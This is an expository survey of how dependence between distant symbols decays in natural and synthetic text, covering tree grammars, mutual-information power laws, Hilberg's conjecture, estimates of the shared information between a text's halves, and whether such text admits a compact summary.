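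Choosing children jointly sometimes makes no difference to the threshold. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (Gu, 2026) studies trees in which children come in groups. With some probability a whole group copies the parent, and otherwise its members are random. Gu proves that full recovery has the same threshold as counting for groups of two or three. Earlier work had shown that for groups of six or more, recovery can succeed below that threshold when the copying is weak.

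In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) isolate the effect of choosing symbols jointly. They start with a grammar whose leaves determine the root exactly, then change it so that the symbols at a chosen level are drawn independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as before. Each leaf on its own is as informative about the root as before, but the leaves together no longer determine it with certainty.

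The root can be recovered exactly from a whole text and still not be a natural latent for its halves. In the 32-symbol grammar, the left half determines the root's left child, but on average eight rules have that left child, and they may belong to different roots, so the left half may not determine the root. In the extreme case, all 1,024 pairs are legal and each symbol has 32 rules. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that all texts are then equally likely, so the leaves are independent and the two halves share no information. The whole text still determines the root exactly.

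The model also shows how much data it takes to see slow decay. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, detecting the correlation in the 32-symbol grammar takes about 340 texts for neighbouring leaves and about 1.4 million for leaves four to seven places apart. With fewer texts, sampling noise hides the correlation, so the dependence seems to stop at a shorter distance than it does.

### Does a power law mean that a text is critical?

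A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible tokens. Users can adjust this distribution by setting a sampling temperature T. The program then raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Low temperatures favour the likeliest tokens and can make the text repetitive, while high temperatures can make it incoherent. Natural-looking text with long-range correlations appears in between, so language models may have a critical temperature, as magnets do.

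In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) tested whether changing the sampling temperature produces a critical point in text from a known grammar. Their main grammar had 16 symbols and a binary tree ten levels deep, so each text contained 1,024 tokens. Every pair of symbols was legal and had exactly one possible parent, but some rules were far more probable than others. Because Kühn and Rosenow knew the grammar, they could use belief propagation to compute the exact probabilities for each next token without training a network. They rescaled these probabilities at a range of temperatures, generated 20 million texts at each temperature, and measured the mutual information between the last token and each earlier token.

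A power law fitted the decay better than an exponential at every temperature they tested. Raising the temperature weakened the dependence and made it fall faster, but the exponent changed smoothly. They found no plateau like the one in a magnet below its critical temperature, and no switch to exponential decay.

The evidence is less complete at high temperatures because mutual information below about 10⁻⁵ bits could not be distinguished from sampling noise, which sometimes left only two or three levels of the tree to fit. Even so, the power law's advantage over the exponential was largest at temperatures of 1 and above, where its error was about a tenth of the exponential's. At the lowest temperatures, its error was about 0.8 times the exponential's.

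Kühn and Rosenow also tried grammars in which most strings of symbols were illegal. Raising the temperature can't make an impossible token possible, so the tokens stayed dependent at high temperatures and the exponent levelled off. When the grammar allowed occasional violations, the dependence weakened at high temperatures, much as it had in the main grammar. In both cases the decay still followed a power law.

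They explain the results with the binary tree of copied symbols, which is an Ising magnet whose bonds form a tree. Heating this magnet lowers θ and makes correlations decay faster, but the decay always remains a power law. The comparison is only approximate, because the sampling temperature acts on one token at a time and isn't the temperature of the magnet.

The tree magnet has a transition that this measurement would miss. As θ falls through 0.707, the exponent of the mutual information between two leaves passes smoothly through 2, but the leaves as a whole stop revealing the root. Smooth changes in two-point mutual information therefore don't rule out a sharp change in what long stretches of text reveal. Kühn and Rosenow acknowledge that dependence spread over many tokens could behave differently.

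Kühn and Rosenow report that Nakaishi and colleagues generated texts with two trained language models, GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023), and converted each text into a sequence of 512 grammatical tags such as "noun" and "verb". Nakaishi's team found signs of a critical point between a repetitive phase at low temperatures and an incoherent one at high temperatures. These signs included correlations that fell as a power of distance and statistics that settled slowly near the transition.

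These findings are compatible with those of Kühn and Rosenow, because the two studies measured different things and a trained network can have a transition that the same sampling procedure would not produce from a simple grammar. Nakaishi and colleagues also found power laws throughout the incoherent phase, with faster decay only at still higher temperatures, so even in their data a power law didn't show that the model was at the critical point.

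At θ = 0.917, covariance on the binary tree falls as r^(−1/4), the same power law as in the two-dimensional magnet at its critical temperature. But the two systems need summaries of very different sizes. Two adjacent halves of the magnet share information in proportion to the length of the boundary between them, while the two sides of a cut in the tree's text share at most about log₂ L bits.

A power law that extends over a long enough range rules out a Markov chain with only a few states. Someone who knows how the text was generated can learn more from the exponent. If every symbol copies its parent independently, covariance that falls more slowly than 1/r means the leaves retain information about the root. Without that knowledge, the exponent can mislead. The leaves determine the root exactly in the 32-symbol grammar, where the exponent is 3, but carry almost no information about it in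 the tree with θ = 0.6, where the exponent is only 1.47.

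## Dependence between distant characters in English text

Nobody has written down the rules that generate English prose, so researchers have to estimate the dependence between distant characters from samples of text. One method is to count pairs of characters a fixed distance apart and compare the counts with what chance would produce. Another is to measure how much a language model's predictions improve when it is given more of the preceding text. Both methods detect dependence over thousands of characters, but only the second can test whether earlier text still helps predict what follows once the recent text is known.

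### Counting pairs of letters

In *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* (1994), Ebeling and Pöschel counted pairs of symbols in *Moby Dick* (1.2 million letters) and Grimm's *Tales* (1.4 million letters). They reduced each text to 32 symbols: the lowercase letters, a few punctuation marks, the space, and one symbol for any number. The mutual information between two symbols was clearly visible up to a distance of about 25 letters, followed by a slowly falling tail. They fitted the tail between 25 and 1,000 letters with a constant plus a term proportional to n^(−0.37), where n is the distance in letters.

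The constant is an effect of sampling, not a property of the books. In any finite text, chance makes some pairs a little too common and others a little too rare, and deviations in either direction add to the measured mutual information. For N independent pairs from an alphabet of v symbols, Kühn and Rosenow give the resulting bias as about

(v − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 32 symbols and a text as long as *Moby Dick*, the bias is about 0.0006 bits. At a distance of 100 letters, the fitted tail is a quarter as large as the constant, so a small error in the constant would noticeably change the exponent.

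Lin and Tegmark later plotted the same quantity for larger texts, for 178 million base pairs of human DNA, and for 5,727 notes by Bach. All the curves fell roughly as power laws. But the long-range part seemed to be dominated by poems in their French sample and by HTML-like markup in their Wikipedia sample, so some of the dependence in these curves may come from verse and formatting rather than ordinary prose.

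### A slow tail in web pages

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had enough data to make the sampling bias much smaller. Their main source was C4, a filtered collection of more than 365 million web documents. They allowed 93 different characters, took the first 37,000 characters of each page that was long enough, and repeated the count on 5,000-character segments of English Wikipedia. With about a billion pairs, the formula gives a bias of 6 × 10⁻⁶ bits. The true bias may be somewhat higher, because pairs from the same page are not independent.

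In both collections, strong correlations die out over 5 to 10 characters, about the length of a word or two, but weak correlations extend for thousands of characters. In C4, the mutual information between characters falls as d^(−0.12), where d is the distance between them, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. At that rate, the distance must grow about 320-fold to halve the mutual information, whereas in the critical magnet a fourfold increase is enough. In Wikipedia, the mutual information is smaller and seems to fall more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

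It is hard to tell such a small exponent from a faster decay towards a constant. Relative to the value at distance 100, the curve

0.46 + 0.56 (d/100)^(−0.3)

stays within 5 per cent of (d/100)^(−0.12) all the way from distance 100 to distance 10,000. Yet it levels off at 0.46, while the pure power law goes to zero. A collection of many different documents could easily contribute a constant of this kind.

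### What pooling documents can do

Scheibner and colleagues compare how often each pair of characters occurs with how often its two characters occur in the whole collection. Any difference in letter frequencies between documents therefore counts as dependence between characters. For example, suppose that digits make up 1 per cent of the characters on half of all web pages and 5 per cent on the other half, and that the characters on every page are in random order. Finding one digit makes it more likely that the page has many digits, and so that any other character on it is a digit. Two characters on the same page then share about 0.00012 bits of information at every distance, about 20 times the sampling bias.

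Pooling documents can also create a tail that decays slowly, even if correlations fall exponentially within each document. Suppose the correlation length is 10 characters in a quarter of the documents, 100 in another quarter, 1,000 in another and 10,000 in the rest. If all the documents have the same letter frequencies, the correlation in the whole collection is the average over documents. Starting from 1, it falls to 0.82 at distance 10, 0.57 at distance 100, 0.32 at distance 1,000 and 0.09 at distance 10,000.

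Document length can have a similar effect. When researchers join documents end to end, two distant characters often come from different documents, so the decay partly reflects how long the documents are. When they keep documents of unequal length separate, only the longer ones supply pairs at large distances, so the mix of documents changes with distance. Scheibner and colleagues avoid both problems because each segment lies within one document and all segments from the same collection have equal length.

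Their method does not remove differences in letter frequency or in correlation length. One way to control for letter frequency would be to shuffle the characters within each segment and repeat the count. Shuffling destroys the order but keeps each document's letter frequencies, so any mutual information that remains above the sampling bias comes from differences between documents. If the original curve approaches this level at large distances, the apparent power law is partly a plateau.

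As another control, researchers could look for decay within documents. For each document, they could measure how far its character pairs depart from what its own letter frequencies predict, then average these departures over all documents. Chance departures are both positive and negative, so they mostly cancel in the average. Averaging the mutual information of individual documents would not work, because mutual information is never negative and chance departures would therefore leave a positive bias. With 93 characters, this bias is about 0.17 bits in a single 37,000-character segment. Researchers would also have to compare groups of similar documents to find out whether a mixture of correlation lengths produces the tail.

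### Bursts of topical words

Pooling separate documents cannot fully explain slow correlations, because they also occur within single books. Ebeling, Neiman and Pöschel (1995), in *Dynamic entropies, long-range correlations and fluctuations in complex linear structures*, cut *Moby Dick* into pieces and shuffled them. Shuffling whole pages was enough to destroy the long-range correlations, so they depend on the order of the pages. The paper describes them as slow drifts in the book's composition. Conversations, for instance, have many short words and therefore many spaces, while descriptions and philosophical passages have longer words, so a single book combines different kinds of text, as a pool of documents does.

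Words tied to a topic are spread especially unevenly through a text and tend to cluster in certain parts of it, a pattern called burstiness. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) illustrates this with *On the Origin of Species*, which contains "islands" 143 times, "instinct" 67 times and "however" 82 times.

In *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (2012), Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti connected these bursts to the correlations between letters. In ten novels, they marked each occurrence of a chosen letter or word with a 1 and every other position with a 0. Using only two symbols keeps the sampling bias small enough to study a single book. They measured the gaps between successive 1s. If occurrences were random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to their mean. In *War and Peace*, the standard deviation is 0.83 times the mean for the letter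 "e" and 3.86 times the mean for the word "prince", which appears in clusters separated by long absences.

They also counted the 1s in stretches of length t and measured how the variance of the count grew with t. If occurrences are independent, the variance grows in proportion to t. If it grows as t^γ with γ between 1 and 2, correlations fall as t^(γ−2). They found γ = 1.39 for "e" and γ = 1.68 for "prince", so both have long-range correlations. When they shuffled the order of the gaps between occurrences, "prince" kept its correlations and "e" lost them. The correlations of "prince" thus come mainly from its bursts, and those of "e" from the order of short and long gaps.

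Two further experiments show that the correlations between letters come from words, and depend much more on where the words occur in the book than on how they are spelled. When Altmann and colleagues randomly shuffled words of the same length, the average γ for letters in the ten novels fell from 1.26 to 1.07, close to the value for no long-range correlation. When they instead replaced each distinct word with a random string of the same length, used throughout the book, γ fell only to 1.20. The shuffling also left every space in place, so the alternation between short and long words cannot account for most of the correlation between letters.

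In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between tokens instead of letters. They used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of a weak correlation, so doubling a correlation's exponent makes it comparable with exponents for mutual information.

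| Text | Units | Exponent for mutual information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | characters | 0.12 | Scheibner and colleagues |
| *Moby Dick* and Grimm's *Tales* | letters | 0.37 | Ebeling and Pöschel |
| *War and Peace*, "prince" | characters | about 0.6 | Altmann and colleagues |
| *War and Peace*, "e" | characters | about 1.2 | Altmann and colleagues |
| TinyStories | tokens | about 1.8 | Cagnetta and colleagues |
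| WikiText, up to about 32 tokens | tokens | about 1.9 | Cagnetta and colleagues |

These exponents are too far apart to support a single rate of decay for English. The studies cover different units and distances, and in WikiText the rate changes at about 32 tokens. The pooled web pages have by far the slowest decay, as one would expect if differences between pages add a constant, but the other differences between the studies could also explain this. Even the power-law form is uncertain. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) reports a related measurement on novels, in which a power of the logarithm of string length often fits the entropy of strings at least as well as a power of the length itself.

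### Code length against context length

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. He thought their uncertainty levelled off after about 100 letters of context, though Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a continuing decline.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, a code based on the model uses log₂(1/p) bits for it, which is one bit when p is ½ and three bits when p is ⅛. The code length is the average number of bits per token. It cannot be lower than the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains even for an ideal predictor with the same context.

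Scheibner and colleagues measured code length with OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and a model they trained. On C4, code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Poetry had a longer code length, which seemed to level off. The poetry test strings were about 8,000 characters long, longer than most poems, so much of the earlier context may have come from other poems. Scheibner and colleagues caution that differences between genres could also reflect the contents of the models' training data.

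A falling conditional entropy is stronger evidence than a correlation between pairs, because correlations can reach much farther than the interactions that cause them, as they do in the critical magnet. For text, the test is whether older context adds anything once recent context is known:

H(next | last N) − H(next | last 2N) = I(next; older N | last N).

If the right side is positive, the older characters help predict the next one even when the last N are known. In the two-letter chain, the right side is zero from N = 1 onwards, even though distant letters remain correlated. If each character in English depended only on the previous R characters, the conditional entropy would stop falling once the context reached R, so a decline that continues to 10,000 characters rules out any fixed window shorter than that.

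This argument is about conditional entropy, but the experiment measures code length. Suppose a model predicts the two-letter chain but isn't given the probability of a switch. It can estimate that probability from the context, so its code length falls by smaller and smaller amounts as the context grows, even though each letter depends only on the one before it. This is less of a concern for the language models, which were trained on vast amounts of English. For three of the four models, the average uncertainty of the predictions also closely matched the code length, as it would if the predictions were nearly ideal. Scheibner and colleagues note that a match could have other causes. Cagnetta and colleagues add that a model trained on one collection and tested on another need not converge to the right entropy.

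Another weakness of the C4 test is that its strings began near the start of each document. Longer contexts therefore went with later positions, and later parts of a document might be easier to predict. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, removed this problem by choosing passages at fixed positions in 500 books and 500 scientific documents and giving the models increasing amounts of the text before each passage. The code length fell with each of twelve doublings of the context, and the curves were nearly the same at different positions. Each reduction was only about a fifth smaller than the one before. Computer code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law.

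### Direct dependence, a shared variable or a hierarchy

Scheibner and colleagues consider three explanations for the continuing decline. Each has different consequences for a summary of the text so far.

Distant characters may depend on each other directly. A surname on the first page of a report can reappear, letter for letter, 10,000 characters later, and a reader couldn't recover it from a general description of the report. A summary would then have to keep every detail that might reappear, so it would grow with the text, as it does for Dębowski's machine that prints long numbers twice. The models' predictions are consistent with some dependence of this kind. As the context grows, the models predict a rising share of tokens with near certainty, which accounts for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. Repeated names and phrases would have this effect, but other regularities could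 too.

Alternatively, the whole document may share a hidden variable, such as its subject or style. Distant passages would be independent given this variable, and the code length would fall because a longer context identifies the variable more precisely. A small variable would be a compact summary, and it would be close to a natural latent if any long passage were enough to identify it. Scheibner and colleagues object that the code length should level off once the context has identified the variable. They see no plateau on C4, so they conclude that the variable would have to leave very little uncertainty, less than half a bit per character.

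*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) fits their curves with a hidden variable that leaves more uncertainty. In this model, each document has its own version of a grammar, and a reader learns one bit about that version whenever a rule appears for the first time. New rules keep appearing, but less and less often, so the code length falls slowly towards a floor. The fitted floor is 0.7 to 0.8 bits per character for C4 and 1.2 for poetry. The fits are mostly good, but at the longest contexts the curves for Llama and Qwen are still falling while the fitted curves flatten, so the true floor could be lower.

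The hidden variable in De Giuli's model, the grammar, is not compact. The information a text contains about its grammar grows as a power of the text's length, and in the fits to C4, ten times as much text contains about twice as much of this information. So a variable can be common to a whole document and still take more bits to describe as the document gets longer.

The third explanation is a hierarchy, in which words depend on sentences, sentences on paragraphs, and so on. If English resembled the tree of copied symbols, an exact summary of a text of length L would need only about log₂ L numbers.

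The savings from longer contexts are evidence against the most compact versions of the last two explanations. If a hidden variable consists of k adjustable numbers, the reader's remaining uncertainty about them after N characters adds about k/(2N ln 2) bits per character, so each doubling of the context saves half as much as the one before. In a tree with a fixed set of symbols, savings also have to shrink about this fast, on average, because the two sides of a cut share so little information. Lufkin and colleagues found that savings shrink by only about a fifth per doubling. A hierarchy could still fit this result if its higher levels contained more information, so that a chapter took more bits to describe than a sentence. But then the summary would grow faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

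Lufkin and colleagues also tested whether the order of the earlier text matters. They cut it into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the chunk next to the passage the model had to predict. Shuffling made the earlier text less helpful, especially when the chunks were shorter. If a document's hidden variable only set how often each word occurs, shuffled text would reveal it just as well. The result suggests that order matters over long distances, although models trained on ordinary text may also be bad at using shuffled text.

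## Information shared by the two halves of a text

If the information shared by the two halves of a text keeps growing with the text's length, no summary of bounded size can keep all the information in the first half about the second.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Let H(L) be the entropy of a text of L symbols. The block mutual information between its halves is the entropy they would have if they were independent, minus the entropy they have together:

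I(L) = 2H(L/2) − H(L).

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's guessing experiment as evidence that uncertainty about the next letter falls as 1/√N after N letters of context. Adding up these uncertainties over a whole text gives a total entropy proportional to √L. More generally, if H(L) = A L^β for some β between 0 and 1, then

I(L) = (2^(1−β) − 1) A L^β.

In Hilberg's version, the uncertainty per letter goes to zero as the text gets longer, so a reader who had seen enough of a text could predict almost every letter that followed. A relaxed version of the conjecture avoids this by setting H(L) = hL + A L^β, where h is the uncertainty per letter that remains in a very long text and β is called the Hilberg exponent. The term hL cancels when we subtract H(L) from 2H(L/2), so the halves still share an amount of information proportional to L^β.

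The exponent also determines how much a longer context helps. Each doubling of the context reduces the code length by 2^(β−1) times as much as the previous doubling did. For example, if each reduction is a fifth smaller than the one before, β is about 0.68.

Small differences in β matter a great deal for long texts. When a text lengthens from 1,000 to 1,000,000 symbols, a quantity proportional to log L doubles, while one proportional to L^0.5 grows 32-fold and one proportional to L^0.8 grows 251-fold.

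### Estimates of the exponent

Hilberg's estimate of β, about 0.5, came from contexts of at most 100 letters, where spelling and the grammar of a single sentence account for much of the predictability. Scheibner and colleagues found that beyond 100 letters, code length falls much more slowly than the earlier part of the curve suggests. A slower fall means a larger β, so Hilberg's estimate is probably too low for long texts.

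Later researchers used compression programs, which can handle millions of symbols. They compressed the two halves of a text separately, then compressed the whole text, and estimated the shared information by subtracting the compressed size of the whole from the total compressed size of the halves. This gave a β of about 0.95. Chen and colleagues consider it an overestimate, because no program compresses text perfectly and the wasted bits can add to the apparent growth. A compression program also starts without any information about English. It has to learn the vocabulary and grammar twice when it compresses the halves separately but only once when it compresses them together, so the estimate includes much of that vocabulary and grammar as shared information.

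The same caution applies to a widely quoted exponent, β = 0.8. Dębowski (2022) reports this value for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, and treats it as equivalent to the power-law fall in a language model's excess code length as training data grows. With β = 0.8, the excess falls as the −0.2 power of the amount of data. But a model in training is learning the language itself, which someone summarising a novel for an English speaker can take for granted.

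In *Tensor Networks and Efficient Descriptions of Classical Data*, Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021) estimated the shared information in Wikipedia text directly from samples and also found a power law, with an exponent of 0.82. Their texts had at most 200 symbols, and the method works poorly with so many variables. Chen and colleagues point out that the estimates imply the first 50 symbols of a text share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible.

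Chen and colleagues replaced these methods with a large language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B. The model assigned a probability to the second part of each passage twice, with and without the first part in its context. The average difference in code length is an estimate of the shared information. As a check, they used a second estimator that replaces the empty context with the first part of another passage chosen at random. They applied both estimators to Wikipedia and to a collection of books published before 1919.

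In both collections, the shared information grew as a power of length across thousands of tokens. For cuts away from the middle, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, and the second estimator gave slightly lower values than the first.

Chen and colleagues argue that the true exponents are probably higher than their estimates, because two errors flatten the measured curve. When the model has no context, it treats the second part of a passage as the opening of a document, even though the cut may fall mid-sentence. This overstates the shared information in short passages. In long passages, the model probably fails to use everything in the first part, which understates the shared information. Weaker models should make this second error worse, and estimates from DeepSeek V3 and the smaller LLaMA 3.1 70B were lower for long passages from the books. Their results still looked more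 like a power law than a logarithm.

Other errors could push the estimates up. A model better suited to modern prose will predict a Victorian novel badly until it has processed some of the text. The improvement then counts as shared information, even though a reader used to Victorian novels would gain less. Old books are also freely available online, so LLaMA may have memorised some of them during training and used the first part of a passage to recognise the book.

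| Estimate | Length of text | β | Growth from 1,000 to 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilberg, from human guesses | up to 100 letters | 0.5 | 32-fold |
| Compression programs | millions of symbols | 0.95 | 708-fold |
| Lu and colleagues | up to 200 symbols | 0.82 | 288-fold |
| Dębowski, six languages | various | 0.8 | 251-fold |
| Chen and colleagues | thousands of tokens | 0.6 to 0.83 | 63-fold to 309-fold |

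The last column assumes that each power law continues to a million symbols, which nobody has shown. A high power of the logarithm can look like a power law over a limited range. For example, (log L)^5.3 and L^0.8 both grow about 40-fold between lengths of 100 and 10,000, and their growth up to 1,000 differs by only about a third. From 10,000 to a million, the first grows about nine-fold and the second another 40-fold.

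In Tanaka-Ishii's measurement on novels, powers of the logarithm often fitted the data at least as well as a power law did, which is a reason not to extrapolate a fitted power law too far. The measurement is only weak evidence about what the two halves of a long book share, because it used repeated strings of up to about 60 characters, gave extra weight to common strings, and did not separate the steady term hL from the rest.

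### Two sequences with the same correlations between their ends

Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of random sequences to show that two-point mutual information does not determine the Hilberg exponent. Every number in the sequences follows a bell curve, and each sequence is four times as long as the previous one in its family.

Both families start with the same short sequence of four correlated numbers. To build a sequence of 16, we write independent copies of the short sequence as columns and add columns of random noise until there are four columns. We then mix the four numbers in each row by a fixed rule and read off the rows one after another. Repeating the procedure gives sequences of 64, 256 and so on. The only difference is that the first family uses three copies and one column of noise at each stage, while the second uses one copy and three columns of noise.

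The mixing happens within rows, and no row crosses the middle of the sequence, so it neither creates nor destroys information shared by the two halves. In the first family, the new halves share whatever the halves of each of the three copies shared, so quadrupling the length roughly triples the shared information, which gives a power law with exponent log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79. The second family has only one copy, so the mixing leaves the shared information unchanged. A final step links neighbouring numbers in adjacent rows, including the two on either side of the middle. This adds a limited amount of shared information at every stage, so the total grows as log L.

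The correlation between the first and last numbers nevertheless has the same strength in both families. In the second family, each stage multiplies it by 5/16. In the first, each of the three copies contributes 5/16 of the previous correlation, but the mixing recipe gives one contribution the opposite sign, so it cancels one of the other two and leaves 5/16. Each fourfold increase in length therefore reduces the two-point mutual information between the ends to about a tenth of its previous value.

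After eight stages, each sequence contains 65,536 numbers. In the first kind, the two halves share at least about 2,000 times as much information as the halves of the original four numbers. In the second kind, the shared information has grown only by the small amounts added in seven linking steps. Someone who measured only the dependence between the two ends could not tell which sequence had a compact summary.

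For this reason Chen and colleagues reject the comparison between language and critical physical systems. A row of spins from the critical magnet resembles the second family because the information its halves share grows as the logarithm of its length. Chen and colleagues' measurements indicate that English belongs to the first family.

### Learning a fixed set of parameters

Whether a logarithm or a power law is more plausible depends on what the two halves share. They might share a fixed set of parameters, such as how formal the writing is or how often the author uses dialogue.

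A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case. After N tosses, an observer knows the bias to within about 1/√N, and so can distinguish about √N possible values. Identifying one of √N values takes ½ log₂ N bits. If there are k independent numbers to learn, the text contains about (k/2) log₂ N bits about them, plus a constant.

Call the whole set of numbers θ. If the halves of the text are independent once θ is known, then

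I(first half; second half) = I(first half; θ) + I(second half; θ) − I(whole text; θ).

Substituting the logarithm into each term gives (k/2) log₂ L − k bits, plus a constant. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only k/2 bits, or 500 bits if k is 1,000. Tanaka-Ishii credits 2001 work by William Bialek and colleagues with identifying logarithmic growth as a distinct regime.

The formula applies only when the text is long enough to determine all k numbers fairly well. In shorter texts, a reader has yet to learn much about many of the numbers, and the shared information can grow faster than a logarithm. A model with a huge but fixed number of parameters could therefore approximately follow a power law over thousands of tokens and depart from it in longer texts.

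### A stock of facts that never runs out

For power-law growth to continue forever, longer texts must keep revealing new details worth remembering. Łukasz Dębowski explains this in terms of the facts that a text mentions repeatedly. A longer text has room for facts too obscure to appear in a shorter one.

A text could consist entirely of statements such as "fact 17 is true" or "fact 203 is false". The list of facts is infinite, and a fair coin toss decides in advance whether each one is true. Each statement concerns fact k with probability proportional to 1/k², so low-numbered facts come up most often. The two halves share exactly one bit for each fact that appears in both. A text of 1,000 statements has about 18 such facts on average, and a text of 1,000,000 has about 570. This is the 32-fold growth that corresponds to β = 0.5, and other probabilities give other exponents.

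Any summary of the first half must include every fact that the second half will mention again, but someone who has read only the first half can't tell which facts those are. In the longer text, each half mentions about 980 facts, about 400 of which do not appear in the other half. Given the complete list of facts, the two halves would be independent, but the full list can't be recovered from either half alone, so it isn't a natural latent.

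Two individual statements in this text share 0.4 bits on average at any distance, because the statements are in random order. Real text is not quite like this, because its correlations weaken with distance and its earlier parts become less useful when shuffled.

A finite hidden Markov model limits how much information the past and future of a text can share, so no such model can fully describe English if Hilberg's conjecture is true at all lengths. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) investigates whether the growth of shared information is linked to an estimate of the number of hidden states behind a text.

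Dębowski also proved a theorem linking facts to vocabulary. As Dębowski (2011) states it informally, a text of n symbols that repeatedly describes n^β independent facts must contain at least n^β / log n different words. In real texts, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, a pattern known as Heaps' law. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) names this law and Hilberg's hypothesis as the starting points of the theory.

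The theorem allows us to infer many words from many facts, but not the reverse. Typing at random, including on the space bar, also produces a vocabulary that grows as a power of the length of the text, yet the two halves of that text share no information. Heaps' law is therefore consistent with an unlimited number of facts but is poor evidence for it.

### Uncertainty about a document's grammar

The reusable detail can be grammar as well as facts about the world. In De Giuli's theory, it is the grammar of each document, which includes any habit of combining symbols, not only the rules taught in school.

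The theory concerns random context-free grammars with N hidden symbols. Each symbol can turn into any pair of symbols, so there are N³ possible rules, or 64,000 when N is 40. Each rule has a random weight, and the grammar temperature determines how unequal the weights are. The grammar's behaviour depends on x, the temperature multiplied by log N. When x is below 1/8, the grammar is in a frozen regime, where a text mostly uses a limited set of rules. When x is above 1/2, the text becomes what De Giuli calls babbling, with little structure to learn. In the frozen regime, the number of different rules a text uses depends on its length, and the theory also reproduces Heaps' law.

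In the fits to web pages, information about the grammar roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in length, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3. A thousandfold increase in length would then make the shared information about eight times as large, far less growth than Chen and colleagues' exponents imply.

Much of the disagreement may come from the floor that code length approaches in De Giuli's fits. A higher floor leaves less for the reader to learn, and the curve has to approach it faster, which lowers β. If the fitted floor is too high, the fits underestimate β. Chen and colleagues compare code lengths with and without the first part of a passage, so they don't have to estimate a floor.

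A grammar with a fixed number of symbols also has a fixed number of rules. Once a text has used all the rules that matter, the reader can only refine estimates of how common they are, and the information shared by the two halves should grow only logarithmically with the text's length. In this theory, a power law therefore holds over a range of lengths that depends on the size of the grammar.

### A hierarchy with more detail at the top

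In the tree of copied symbols, the two halves shared less than one bit because only the root connected them, and the root held one bit. The information shared by the halves of a tree can follow a power law if the higher nodes hold more bits.

In one example, a binary tree generates a text, and each node above ℓ symbols holds √ℓ bits, which are set by fair coin tosses at the root. The root of a text of a million symbols holds 1,000 bits. Each of its two children stands above 500,000 symbols and so holds about 707 of the root's bits. Every bit goes to at least one child, so about 414 bits must go to both. The tree divides the bits in the same way at each level down to the single symbols, each of which displays one bit. A reader who knows the bits' routes can recover from each half all the bits it received, so the two halves share about 414 bits. In a text of 1,000 symbols, they would share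 about 13. This again gives β = 0.5, and larger or smaller nodes give other exponents.

If the tree's routes are chosen at random, the probability that two symbols r places apart display the same bit falls roughly as r^(−0.5), and so does their covariance. Covariance in the tree of copied symbols decays at the same rate when θ = 0.84. The two halves of a million-symbol text from that tree share at most 0.4 bits of information.

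A natural interpretation of such a hierarchy is that the rest of a book depends on more details of a chapter than of a sentence, because a chapter has more characters, places and unresolved questions. But the measured exponents cannot distinguish this hierarchy from an unordered stock of facts, because both can produce any β between 0 and 1.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, looked for a hierarchy in real texts. They had a language model divide each of 925 short stories into at most four coherent chunks, then repeat this on each chunk, down to single tokens where possible. They compared the results with a random model that divides a text by placing three dividers at random positions, then repeats this on every piece. At each level, the chunk sizes in the stories were similar to those in the random model. The best-fitting maximum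 number of chunks per division was two for children's stories written by AI, three for those written by people, four for fiction and six for modern poetry.

The random trees for fiction have an entropy of about 3.6 bits per token. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.7 bits per token when predicting the same stories. Zhong and colleagues suggest that hierarchical structure could account for much, or even most, of the information in a text.

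The close match is probably misleading. A tree records only where the divisions fall, so "the dog barked" and "the cat slept" can have the same tree. If the tree accounted for 3.6 of the 3.7 bits, the choice of words would add almost no information. It seems more likely that the trees of real stories are much less random than the model's trees, even though their chunks have similar sizes.

The steady rate of new information, h, cancels out of the block mutual information. In the random model, the first division of a 1,000-token story contains about 27 bits, and that of a million-token text would contain about 57, so the information at the top of the tree grows only logarithmically with the text's length. To produce a power law, the higher nodes would have to hold information about each chunk's content as well as its boundaries.

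### What "compact" can mean for a text

If β is below 1, the shared information grows more slowly than the text, so the number of shared bits per symbol goes to zero as the text gets longer. One could argue that this is enough for a summary to count as compact, since even a summary of many pages is tiny compared with a long book.

Chen and colleagues' fits for off-centre cuts show roughly how large the summary would have to be. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the two parts share about 700 bits. If the fitted power laws continued to a million tokens, the two parts would share between about 50,000 and 230,000 bits. At the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured for fiction, the shared information would fall from nearly a fifth of the text's total information at 1,000 tokens to between 1 and 6 per cent at a million.

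That is substantial compression, but the summary is not compact in the sense used so far, because it has to be at least 70 times as large for the long text as for the short one. Wentworth's argument was meant to explain why a few variables are enough to describe how something affects distant things, but this summary takes tens of thousands of bits, which is too many to count as a few variables.

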